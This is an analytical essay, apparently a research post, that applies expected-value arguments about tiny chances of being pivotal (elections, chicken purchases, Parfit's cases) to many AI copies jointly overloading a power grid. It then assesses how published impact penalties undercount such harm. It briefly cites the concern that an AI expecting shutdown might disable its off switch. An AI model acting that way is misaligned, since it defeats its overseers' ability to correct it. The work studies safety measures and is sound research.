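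The chances condition follows from his version of the lower bound on p, as long as the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. That bound depends on upsets usually being narrow. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, the leader in the polls lost 12 times, and only once by more than 10 points.

### Safe seats and tiny chances

Barnett's lower bound on d, the chance that one vote is decisive, is 10u/N, where u is the underdog's chance of winning. The bound shrinks as u does, so a lopsided race needs larger stakes to justify voting. If u is 1% instead of 10%, the benefit per citizen has to be more than 20 times the cost of voting, instead of more than twice. A benefit of $500 per citizen would still justify any cost under $25.

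Elections with several stages can reduce the chance much further. *Ethics and the Expected Consequences of Voting* (2020), published by 1000-Word Philosophy, gives an example in which the stakes of the election are 325 billion units of well-being and voting means a loss of 100 units. With a 1 in 10 million chance, typical of a swing state, the expected net benefit is 32,400 units. With a 1 in a billion chance, it is 225. But *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a model that puts the chance at 1 in 100 trillion for a voter in a state as safe as California. At those odds, the expected benefit is 0.003 units, far less than the 100 units lost by voting.

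80,000 Hours accepts that about 80% of eligible Americans can't hope to change a presidential election, but points out that this gives the other 20% five times the influence they would otherwise have. Quiggin suggests that a large majority may itself be worth something, which would give votes in safe seats some value. If it isn't, expected value is an argument for voting only where the result is in doubt.

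Jason Brennan thinks the chance that one vote decides an election is negligible nearly everywhere. He calculates that when the leading candidate has 50.5% support, one vote for a candidate worth $33 billion to the public has an expected value of $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett works out that, on the same assumptions, an underdog only one point behind is about as likely to win or tie as a one-in-a-million event is to happen 442 times in a row. If d is just 1/N, in an electorate of 122 million, the vote is worth $134.92.

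In a later opinion piece on the website of GISME, an institute at Georgetown University, Brennan cites 1 in 10 million as the most optimistic estimate of a swing-state vote's chance of being pivotal. He advises people to work on election day and give their wages to charity, which he says would do thousands of times more good. His objection concerns what people give up by voting. Barnett compares voting only with staying at home, and voting can be better than that without being the best use of the day. The objection doesn't apply to a heating copy, which can only switch on or hold back.

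Barnett uses a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to answer people who feel that a sensible person should treat one in 100 million as zero. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored every chance of one in a million or less, and each of a reactor's many components had such a chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With many reactors, a catastrophe would come fairly soon. The problem is even starker for the heating copies. If every share is equally likely, each copy's p is one in a million, but a copy that rounded p down to zero would ignore a blackout that it forecasts with a probability of about one half.

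### Doubt about which side is better

A vote for the wrong candidate does harm, so a voter who might be mistaken has to subtract the expected harm from the expected benefit. If r is the probability of having picked the better candidate, the net expected benefit is (2r − 1) times what it would be with certainty. As 80,000 Hours notes, a vote cast with 75% confidence is therefore worth half as much as one cast with certainty, and a vote cast with 50% confidence is worth nothing.

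Close elections make this doubt worse. A voter can decide the result only if about half of the other voters disagree with them, and a modest voter may wonder why their own judgement should be better than theirs. Brennan and Christopher Freiman press this doubt in *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*. In *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2020), Brennan complains that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, measure the effects of charities carefully but simply assign subjective values to candidates.

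80,000 Hours replies that most voters know little and many aren't trying to choose what is best for everyone, so someone who does some research can expect to do better than average. In a survey before the 2014 US election, only 38% of respondents knew which party controlled the House of Representatives. Barnett sets the problem aside by asking what a well-informed citizen should do, which is a fair question but doesn't answer Brennan's point about actual voters. For a heating copy, r is 1 because one more heater can never prevent a blackout.

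Oddly, Brennan ends his Bleeding Heart Libertarians post by granting that telling a large audience to vote is useful, even though no single listener's vote is a form of effective altruism. He judges the message by the combined effect of many listeners' votes, but considers each vote on its own.

### A forecast with two peaks

Barnett's proof assumes that a tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the leader does worse. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, published in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, accept the rest of his argument and attack this premise. They imagine a candidate, Daisy, whom the polls put at 52%, and describe four ways in which 48% could be more likely than 50%:

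- The polls may have missed a group of voters who are hard to reach. Either the pollsters corrected for this or they are wrong by about 4 points.
- A late event, such as a terrorist attack, may move 4% of the voters at once.
- A guru whom 4% of the voters obey may change his mind.
- News of a close race may bring out a minority that usually stays at home.

Liron and Enoch cite the 2016 US presidential election, in which some polls included too few white voters without college degrees and late deciders swung towards Donald Trump. They don't claim to know how often such cases occur.

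The proof doesn't hold if the distribution has two peaks, but p isn't necessarily below 1/n. Suppose Daisy will get about 52% or about 48%, with a standard error of 1 point in each case. A tie is then two standard errors from each peak. The density f there is 5.4 however likely each case is, so p is about 5.4/n. With a standard error of half a point, f drops to 0.03 and p to about 1/(37n), which is too low to meet Barnett's condition. Half a point is about the smallest standard error that Edlin and colleagues can imagine for an election forecast. If the standard error is 2 points or more, the two peaks merge into one.

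In correspondence with Liron and Enoch, Barnett suggested that voters rarely know about such peaks, so a voter's own forecast should still have only one peak. Liron and Enoch answer that people sometimes know a good deal about their own district. They also tentatively suspect that doubt about the shape of a forecast differs in kind from doubt about the result. It is hard to see why this difference should matter for deciding how to act. A voter who isn't sure which forecast is right can average them, and the average has a density at the threshold like any other forecast.

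### More copies without more people

In an election, the voters are among the people affected by the result, so the ratio of people affected to voters, N/n, can't fall below 1. In the $10 example, each vote would have an expected benefit of $83 even if every citizen voted. N and n also tend to grow together, because new voters add to the number of people affected.

An operator can add copies without adding people who are at risk. In the heating example, a blackout costs 2 million people $100 each. With every share equally likely f is 1, so for a million copies

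pH = f × $100 × N/n = 1 × $100 × 2 = $200.

Now suppose the operator sells the program across a continent, to 100 million households that draw power through the same lines. If those lines fail, still only the original 2 million people lose power, so N/n falls from 2 to 0.02, and pH falls to $2.

| Copies | p | pH if the same 2 million people are at risk | pH if the number at risk grows with the copies |
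|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | $200 | $200 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | $20 | $200 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | $2 | $200 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 20 cents | $200 |

With N fixed, the expected impacts of all the copies add up to $200 million in every row, so each copy's expected impact is smaller when there are more copies.

Each copy's expected impact can shrink even as the danger grows. If every count is equally likely, the chance p that one copy is pivotal is about 1/n for n copies, wherever the threshold lies. If the lines still failed at 500,000 heaters, going from 1 million copies to 100 million would raise the chance of a blackout from about 50% to 99.5%, but each copy's expected impact would fall from $200 to $2.

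The number of copies of a program can grow a hundredfold between one election and the next, which no electorate does. Li and Bye's estimates of hardware capacity are as high as the figures in the last two rows of the table.

The effect of adding copies depends on how the operator adds them. If each new household also depends on the grid that may fail, N rises with n, as it does in an election, and pH stays at $200. If the operator splits the existing work, giving each household a hundred copies that control one small heater each, pH falls to $2 but each copy's saving falls to 1 cent, so pH is still 200 times the saving. The ratio falls only when each new copy brings a full new saving and puts nobody new at risk. With 200 million copies of that kind and μ at 1, pH equals the $1 that each copy saves.

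## Does the argument hold when the threshold is hidden or cushioned?

Most collective harms, unlike elections, have no published threshold. Nobody knows how many extra fish a village can take before the stock in its lake collapses, or how far chicken sales must fall before a company raises fewer birds. Philosophers who apply expected value to such harms have argued mostly about the chicken case. The supply chain between shopper and farm hides the threshold and may also absorb small changes in demand. A power grid also has a hidden threshold and a cushion, because households can't see the load at which the grid will fail and operators keep capacity in reserve.

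### One purchase in twenty-five

Peter Singer gave the basic argument in 1980, and Alastair Norcross put figures on it in 2004. Budolfson (2018) quotes both passages in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* to attack them. One person who gives up chicken will probably save no birds, because farms respond only to large changes in demand. Singer replies that a utilitarian should value a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds as highly as the certainty of saving ten. Norcross supposes that an American eats 25 chickens a year and that the industry cuts production each time 10,000 people give them up. Each cut spares 250,000 chickens a year, so a person with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one spares 25 a year in expectation, the same number they would have eaten.

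*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) gives the most detailed version of the argument. A butcher sells chickens one at a time but orders them in crates of 25. Each time he sells 25, he orders another crate, and a farm raises 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, since the expected effect of a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100 is also one chicken.

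Kagan then corrects a detail. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, any of them could have prevented the order, not only the last in the queue. If 67 people buy, none of them could have changed the order, because 66 purchases would also have led to two new crates. So the shopper needs to know the probability that the day's total will be a multiple of 25. This is the heating example with a threshold at every 25th purchase instead of a single one at 500,000.

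### When the expected effect equals the average

Kagan's result requires the shopper to be equally likely to be anywhere between one trigger and the next. To see what this does, let D(k) be the total harm when k agents act. The expected effect of one more act is

Σ P(k) × [D(k + 1) − D(k)]

where P(k) is the probability that k others act. If there are n agents in all, k can be anything from 0 to n − 1. When all n of those values are equally likely, each P(k) is 1/n, and every intermediate harm appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, leaving

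[D(n) − D(0)]/n.

This is the average effect, the harm that all n agents do together divided by n. *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (Hedden 2020) relies on the same cancellation, which works whether the harm comes in one large step, in many small ones or as a smooth slope. This is why a heating copy that assigns equal probability to every share is charged $200 wherever the threshold lies, and designers could calculate that charge without knowing the threshold.

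When triggers repeat, as they do at the butcher's, the argument holds even if the shopper is much less uncertain than this. The next table shows the expected effect of a purchase, as a percentage of the average effect, when the forecast of the day's sales is a bell curve centred either midway between two triggers or on a trigger.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Centred midway between triggers | Centred on a trigger |
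|---|---|---|
| 25 chickens | 100% | 100% |
| 12.5 chickens | 99% | 101% |
| 6.25 chickens | 43% | 160% |
| 2.5 chickens | 0.003% | 399% |

A shopper whose forecast is typically wrong by half a crate is already in the situation Kagan describes. If the typical error is only two or three chickens, the shopper's chance of being pivotal depends on where the forecast is centred.

Kagan gives an extreme case in which a lobby group phones a shopper with reliable news that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The 67th purchase can't change the order, so its expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their consequences, has no objection to buying the chicken.

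### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson argues that real agents often know a good deal about how far they are from a trigger. In his main example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If sales passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. The average-effect argument implies that buying a shirt causes about one more to exist. But if monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one purchase is pivotal is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of a purchase is that chance multiplied by 5,000 extra shirts, which is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

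Budolfson thinks the meat trade works in a similar way. Shops and wholesalers sell their surplus to makers of pet food and animal feed, so each stage has some slack that can absorb a lost sale. He argues that the slack needn't be large as long as it is reliably there. He compares the shopper to a voter with very good evidence that one candidate is ahead, for whom the chance of a tie is almost zero.

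He also denies that a smaller chance always brings a larger effect to make up for it. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, and when conditions worsen they may feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government usually graze as many cattle as their permits allow. Even if one purchase moved the price of cattle by a cent, it would hardly change the number born. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) quotes a related point that Julia Nefsky made against Kagan in 2011. She argued that a factory farm probably produces as much as its space and money allow, and that if one butcher orders less, the distributor may look for another customer.

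This objection is to the values Kagan gives p and H, not to the formula pH itself, so evidence about supply chains could settle the matter. In a footnote, Budolfson also objects to the principle. Suppose factory farmers deliberately raised more animals and wasted more meat, until no customer could affect production. Each purchase would then be harmless by the expected-value test, and the farmers would have achieved this by causing more suffering.

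A heating company that signs up too many households could do the same by accident. If the forecast turnout is 60% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, a blackout is practically certain, but each copy's charge is about 1.5 cents.

### What the supply chain transmits

Economic data support Kagan's conclusion about chickens better than Budolfson's. Isaacs and colleagues use an estimate from agricultural economics that producers raise about 0.76 more chickens for every additional chicken people consume. The figure is below one because extra demand raises the price, so some other customers buy less. A million extra purchases, spread across the United States over a week, would increase consumption by about half a percent and production by about 760,000 birds.

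Isaacs and colleagues get from a million purchases to one by treating the expected effect of the million as the effect of the first, plus the effect of adding the second, and so on. Those effects average 0.76, so they can't all be close to zero. An ordinary purchase could have a negligible effect only if it were far less likely to matter than most of the others. A shop employee who has studied the store's sales and ordering policy may know this about a particular packet of chicken breasts, but most customers don't.

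Isaacs and colleagues also examine an example that Andrew Chignell designed to have an unresponsive supply chain. A restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month for nearly 20 million sandwiches. It changes the order only if sales leave a band 100,000 sandwiches wide, which hasn't happened in ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches still adds more than 0.08 chickens in expectation, though they leave out the details. Ten years without a change are good evidence that the order won't change next month, but they don't make it certain. They concede that a record of a hundred years would make the example more convincing.

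An expected effect well below the average may still outweigh the benefit of acting. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of only 0.01 chickens would count against buying one. With the heating penalty, the average effect is $200 and the saving is $1, so buffers would have to reduce the expected effect to $1, one two-hundredth of the average, before a copy switched on.

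Hedden's main reply to Budolfson is that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. Shoppers who know only that wholesalers sell surplus meat to pet-food makers still don't know where the new threshold is. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate it, since a fall in profits this year may affect farmers' investments several years later. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, agree with Budolfson that the expected and average effects can differ. But they argue that firms build slack into supply chains to cope with uncertainty, and that customers can't tell from this slack how near the next threshold is. They think competition among meat producers makes the industry quite responsive to demand. In a later paper, Norcross also denies that complicated causal mechanisms defeat the calculation.

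Hedden allows one exception, for cases where somebody sets the thresholds to keep them away from expected demand. A shopper could then know that demand was far from a threshold without knowing either number. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in the chicken market, where many independent producers compete and none controls total supply. A power grid fits the exception much better, because an operator chooses the reserve using a forecast of the load. The replies to Budolfson therefore support the heating penalty less strongly than they support the case against buying chicken.

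### Reserve capacity and load forecasts

Suppose the grid operator adds reserve capacity, so that it takes more than 500,000 heaters to bring the grid down. If every share is equally likely, each copy's expected impact stays the same. With a real forecast, the reserve changes it a great deal. The table assumes a bell curve centred on 51%, with a standard error of 3 points.

| Heaters needed to cause a blackout | p | Charge pH | Chance of a blackout | Expected harm to the public |
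|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 in 79,000 | $2,500 | 63% | $126 million |
| 550,000 | 1 in 180,000 | $1,100 | 9% | $18 million |
| 600,000 | 1 in 6.8 million | $30 | 0.13% | $270,000 |
| 650,000 | 1 in 4 billion | 5 cents | 1 in 650,000 | $300 |

With the largest reserve, the charge is too small to stop a copy from switching on. This is the right result, because if 510,000 copies switch on, they save $510,000 in total and the expected harm is about $300. A low charge is not a flaw in the penalty when the group is also unlikely to do harm.

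The danger is a mistaken forecast: a designer who chose the bell curve would underestimate both the expected harm and the charge if the true distribution had fatter tails. With the t distribution used earlier (4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 3 points), the chance of a blackout in the last row is about 0.5%, the expected harm is about $950,000, and the charge rises from 5 cents to $24.

When a precise load forecast puts the total above the threshold, the charge is zero even though the blackout happens. A better estimate of p would not help, because zero is the correct value. The objection is therefore to the principle itself, and it also applies to Kagan's telephone call, where the 67 customers still cause two crates of chickens to be ordered.

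*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the blog philosophyetc.net, separates two versions of this situation. In the version that poses no problem for a moral theory, everyone else is determined to cause the harm whatever one person does. That person has no reason to make a futile sacrifice, and the others are at fault. The theory has a problem only if people who all follow it correctly still cause the harm together. The heating copies fit this second version, since all 510,000 of them may be obeying the same penalty.

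Designers might try charging each copy an equal share of the actual harm, which comes to $392 when 510,000 switch on. Kagan rejects this kind of accounting because a share of the result doesn't measure the difference an act makes. In an example he borrows from Parfit, five people save 25 lives although four would have been enough. Counting shares would credit the fifth person with five lives, and so justify joining the other four instead of saving somebody else who would otherwise die. Similarly, a heating copy would be charged for a blackout it couldn't have prevented.

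### Harms that grow gradually

An overloaded grid may fail gradually, with the voltage sagging first so that lights dim and appliances run badly. Suppose the harm starts when 450,000 heaters are on and rises evenly to $200 million at 550,000, so that each heater in that range adds $2,000. Given the forecast of 51% with a standard error of 3 points, the total has an 89% chance of falling in that range. One copy's expected harm is therefore about $1,770, compared with $2,500 for a sudden failure at 500,000.

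Most of the problem with precise forecasts also disappears when harm increases gradually. A copy that knows 509,999 others will switch on still adds $2,000 of harm, and the penalty counts all of it. The penalty falls to zero only if the copy knows the total will be outside the range over which harm increases.

But the $2,000 is spread over 2 million people, which is a tenth of a cent each. Nobody would notice the difference one heater makes to the lights. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another post on the same blog, describes a survey article in which Nefsky distinguishes a tiny chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a tiny difference. Multiplying by large stakes answers the worry about tiny chances, but it doesn't help if each tiny difference counts for nothing, because then H is also zero.

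Parfit devised the best-known case of this kind, and Kagan adapts it. A thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel the change, but all thousand together cause agony. Parfit holds that an effect can be harmful even if nobody perceives it. Kagan finds that hard to accept for pain, since pain is bad because of how it feels. If no switch changes how the victim feels, no torturer has even a small chance of making things worse.

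Kagan replies that no such case can exist. If the victim were asked "Are you in pain?" at each setting, the answer would be no with no switches on and yes with a thousand on. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, the answer could never change. So at least one switch must make a difference to how the victim feels, even if it is so slight that the victim reports mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. A torturer who doesn't know which switches matter is then in the same position as the shopper. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues more generally that either many of the acts do a little harm each or a few do a lot, and that the expected value is much the same either way.

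Nefsky, who calls this the "Problem of Collective Harm", replied to Kagan in 2011. Hedden reports several of her objections:

- What a victim says may change for reasons other than pain, such as damage to tissue, so a new answer doesn't prove a new feeling.
- Kagan shows at most that some setting feels different from the one before, which doesn't mean that it feels worse.
- Kagan dismisses the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, but removing them all does.
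- Some values are imprecise. If two communities have equal claims to a water supply, a few drops more for one of them doesn't make the division any less fair.

*What Is the Point of Helping?* supports Nefsky's view. It discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which many people could give water to the wounded and no single contribution seems to relieve anyone's suffering.

Hedden thinks Kagan's conclusion doesn't depend on the victim's answers. If A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. So a series of states, each exactly as painful as the last, can't lead from comfort to agony. People can't always tell exactly equal pains from almost equal ones, but this limit on their judgement doesn't change how painful the states are. The same reasoning applies to fairness and anything else that comes in degrees.

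It leaves a gap where outcomes differ in more than one respect. In Hedden's modified torture machine, each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also alternates it between burning and throbbing. Neighbouring settings may then be impossible to rank, so no single switch makes things worse, although all of them together clearly do. Hedden fills the gap with the cancellation described above. If every number of other torturers is equally likely, one more person flipping a switch does not change the probability of any intermediate setting. It only replaces a 1 in n chance that no switches are flipped with a 1 in n chance that all of them are. The argument no longer needs any step to be harmful in itself, but it may fail if the probabilities are not equal.

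For an impact penalty, the answer depends largely on how the designers measure harm. Suppose they record each person's loss in whole cents. If they round the effect of each heater separately, its tenth of a cent per person becomes zero, and half a million heaters appear to do no harm. If they instead round each person's total loss, about one heater in ten raises the recorded figure by a cent for all 2 million people. A copy that doesn't know whether it will trigger such an increase has a 10% chance of adding $20,000, so its expected charge is $2,000, the same as before rounding.

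## Which impact penalties register a one-in-a-million chance of great harm?

So far the penalty on a heating copy has been measured in dollars of public harm, which assumes the designers knew what harm to look for. Most published impact penalties require fewer assumptions because researchers defined impact using more general quantities, such as probabilities, the goals an AI could still achieve, or the states of the world it could still reach.

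To compare these penalties, suppose again that every share of copies is equally likely to switch on, so that p is one in a million and pH is $200. A copy that switches on its heater raises the chance of a blackout from 50% to 50.0001%. A penalty restrains this copy only if it charges more for that difference than the $1 the household saves.

### Changes in probability

Armstrong and Levinstein call their first measure "Twenty billion questions". Designers pick an enormous number of facts to track, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same outcome if they agree on all of these facts. The impact R is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any one outcome:

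R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a full list of values for the tracked facts, X means that the AI is on and ¬X that it is off. The maximum is over all possible lists. To score a single act, X can stand for taking the act and ¬X for doing nothing, a substitution that Naiff and Goel also make.

If the only tracked fact is whether the grid fails tonight, R is one in a million, however many people the blackout would hurt. Designers can multiply R by a large μ, but no single μ is right for every harm. With μ at $200 million, the charge for this blackout is the correct $200. But the charge is also $200 for a one-in-a-million chance of a local power cut that costs 20 people $100 each, when the expected harm is a fifth of a cent.

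Tracking more facts makes R smaller. Suppose the designers add facts that the heater can't affect and that can combine in 1,000 equally likely ways. The blackout then splits into 1,000 outcomes, and the largest change in the probability of any of them is one in a billion. Armstrong and Levinstein want to track millions or billions of facts, which they note would have more combinations than there are particles in the reachable universe. R can't exceed the probability of the most likely outcome, so it would be close to zero even for very destructive acts, as long as some of the tracked facts stayed hard to predict. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention that softer versions of the maximum could work. One such version adds up the sizes of the changes over all outcomes and halves the total, which gives p again however many facts the designers track.

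They exclude the AI's own electricity use from the list of facts, because it reveals at once whether the AI is on, but they allow the whole county's use if the AI's share is too small to detect against the noise. A single heater's use is also too small to detect in the county's load, but half a million heaters together cause the grid to fail.

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been on. Learning of the blackout would hardly help, since a blackout is only 1.000002 times as likely if a given copy switched on as if it didn't. Here too, the result doesn't depend on how many people lose power.

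### Changes in expected utility

Their other main proposal does allow for stakes. Designers assemble a large set of utility functions, each of which ranks worlds by how good they are from some point of view, and R is the largest change that the AI makes to the expected value of any of them:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where E is an expected value, u′ is a utility function from the set and S is a collection of further facts about the world. The maximum is over both u′ and S.

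If S is empty, the penalty on a heating copy depends on which functions the designers included. A function that records only whether the grid is working changes by one in a million. One that records a single resident's losses changes by a hundredth of a cent, and one that adds up everybody's losses changes by pH, or $200. R is the largest of these changes, so the penalty is right if at least one function counts all the people harmed, but R stays tiny if none does. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another very capable system, could choose functions that cover everything humans may care about, and that designers should add others in case the chosen ones miss something.

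The further facts S can cause the opposite problem, a penalty that is too large. S can include the fact that exactly 499,999 other copies will switch on, because that is compatible with this copy's heater being on or off. Given that fact, switching on is certain to cause the blackout, so R is the full $200 million. Because R takes the maximum over S, it no longer depends on p. With μ at 1, no copy would ever switch on, even on an evening when a blackout was practically impossible. To get pH, designers have to restrict S to what the copy knows.

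They also have to set a scale for each utility function. Multiplying a utility function by a million doesn't change its ranking of worlds, but it makes the change in its expected value a million times larger. A common remedy is to rescale every function to run from 0 for the worst possible world to 1 for the best. If the worst world would cost these 2 million people $200 billion, the $200 becomes a change of one billionth on this scale.

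### Changes in what the copy can achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an act changes the AI's ability to pursue goals other than its own. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designers supply a list of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a goal that the AI might have had. For goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the AI could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

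PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the AI maximises its task reward minus λ × PENALTY/SCALE, where λ has the role of μ.

The vertical bars mean that the formula penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues were concerned that an AI expecting its operators to shut it down could disable the off switch to keep its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow this.

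Suppose every auxiliary goal is worth 1 to a heating copy if the grid holds and 0 if it fails. Qᵢ is then 0.5 if the copy does nothing and 0.499999 if it switches on. Dividing the difference by 0.5 gives a ratio of two in a million, however many such goals there are. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. To outweigh the $1 saving, λ would have to be above $500,000. The copy would then give up a dollar to avoid any change of more than two in a million in its own abilities, and warming the house would surely change them by more than that.

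Adding a goal that counts people doesn't fix this, because the penalty divides the change in the goal by SCALE. Suppose the goal is the number of people with power. The copy can expect 1,000,000 of the 2 million to have power if it does nothing, and 999,998 if it switches on. The difference is two people and SCALE is a million people, so the ratio is again two in a million. In a city ten times as large, with the same p, the ratio would be the same.

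The definition allows other scales, such as the penalty for some mild action. If the designers divided by one person and set λ at $100, the charge would be 2 × $100 = $200, which equals pH. This works because the designers listed the number of people with power among the auxiliary goals and put a price on it. Turner and colleagues instead drew their auxiliary rewards at random from values between 0 and 1, since they hoped to show that nobody needs to know in advance what matters.

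A delay between the action and the harm can also remove the penalty. Qᵢ assumes that after the action the AI does whatever is best for goal i, which for a copy that has just overloaded the grid would mean switching the heater off again. If the grid took ten minutes to fail, the copy could still avert the blackout, so Qᵢ would barely change. Turner and colleagues solved a similar problem with delayed effects by simulating several steps of inaction after the act before comparing abilities. For a heating copy, the simulation would leave the heater on long enough to show whether the grid fails.

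*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the same kind of measure far more weight. It combines five objectives for an AI that accepts human correction. One is low impact, which it measures by extending attainable utility preservation to an AI that is uncertain about the state of the world. The weights on the objectives are far enough apart that safety takes priority over the task. If that priority were absolute, even an impact of two in a million would outweigh the dollar, but so would any other trace of impact, and the AI would never turn on a heater. In practice, the AI has to learn an approximation of each objective, and an error of one part in a thousand would hide the blackout's impact.

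### Access to states of the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at which states of the world an AI can still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the AI takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over everything the AI could do. Reachability is 1 for a state the AI is already in, falls as the journey gets longer and is 0 for a state it can never reach.

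The simplest penalty of this kind is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. Its highest value is 1, so an AI that can't restore the baseline pays the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, the average loss of access across all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

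where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state x.

Unless the copy is pivotal, the grid is in the same condition in both s and s′, so the blackout adds nothing to d. If the copy is pivotal, the blackout adds at most 1, so the expected addition is at most p. With one step per minute and a γ of 0.99, an hour without power reduces the reachability of a state that needs electricity from 1 to about 0.55, which limits the expected addition to 0.45 in a million. At a penalty weight of 300, the largest that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the copy's expected penalty would be about a hundredth of a cent. If γ is 1, only permanent losses count, and a blackout that engineers repair by morning adds nothing to d.

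Relative reachability increases with the amount of damage, but the average soon approaches its limit. Suppose a state records only who has electricity, and the AI could originally have brought about any combination. Permanently cutting off one person puts half of all the states out of reach, for a score of 0.5. Cutting off ten people scores 0.999. The score can't exceed 1 even if 2 million people are cut off, so the penalty for the largest blackout is at most twice the penalty for disconnecting one person. Naiff and Goel describe a later variant, the future tasks approach, which is equivalent to relative reachability when the results of actions are certain, and so has the same limit.

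They also point out that these measures are "indexical", meaning that the measures concern what this particular AI can do. A copy in a house with its own generator might lose almost none of its options when the grid fails, so a penalty based on those options would be close to zero even if the copy were certain to cause the blackout.

The experiments on these penalties, from 2018 and 2019, used small grids of squares. Turner and colleagues ran five tests, which checked, for example, whether an AI would push a crate into a corner it couldn't leave, bump into a person or disable its off switch. Their method passed all five when the AI could plan ahead with a perfect model of the grid. As few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties kept a box out of a corner with every baseline,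 while the unreachability penalty failed with every baseline. These were good tests of whether an AI avoids damage it can plainly foresee, but each involved one AI whose own moves did the damage, so none tested how the penalties treat a tiny chance of triggering a collective harm.

With language-model agents, researchers have instead mostly looked for side effects when evaluating a finished agent, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One of its examples is ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the agent's tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. Repeated trials of a heating copy would hardly ever reveal its effect on the grid, because evaluators would need about 3 million simulated evenings for a 95% chance of seeing the copy decide the outcome even once.

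### Adding up the people

The pivot probability p is about f/n, so a penalty keeps its value in a large group only if its measure of harm grows in proportion to n. Measures with a fixed maximum can't do this, and neither can some measures without one. For example, Naiff and Goel write a version of twenty billion questions that takes the largest difference in any single feature of the world. If each feature is one person's loss in dollars, that difference is $100 in a blackout of any size. The table compares this rule with two other ways of combining individual losses, for the original example and for a place a hundred times as large.

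| How the measure combines the losses | 1 million copies, 2 million people | 100 million copies, 200 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss (or average loss) | 0.01 cents | 0.0001 cents |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 14 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Sum | $200 | $200 |

Only the sum grows fast enough to offset the fall in p. The middle rule grows only with the square root of the number of people.

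Krakovna and colleagues give a general formula that can accommodate such a sum. Relative reachability and attainable utility are both special cases of

Σ wₓ × g(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

where Vₓ(s) is the value of state s by some standard x, wₓ is the weight on that standard, and g turns each difference into a charge. If x ranges over people instead of states, Vₓ is each person's wealth, every weight is 1 and g counts only losses, then a pivotal copy's charge is $200 million and the expected charge is $200. Krakovna and colleagues left the weighting of states to future work, and suggested that an AI might learn the weights from human feedback.

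Somebody still has to decide what to add up. Naiff and Goel give the example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to depend on what people care about, though they expect people to agree about impact more easily than about values. One conservative rule they offer sets an act's impact at the largest that any human thinks it has. For the blackout, this rule gives $200 only if at least one person counts everybody's losses, and a hundredth of a cent if each person counts only their own.

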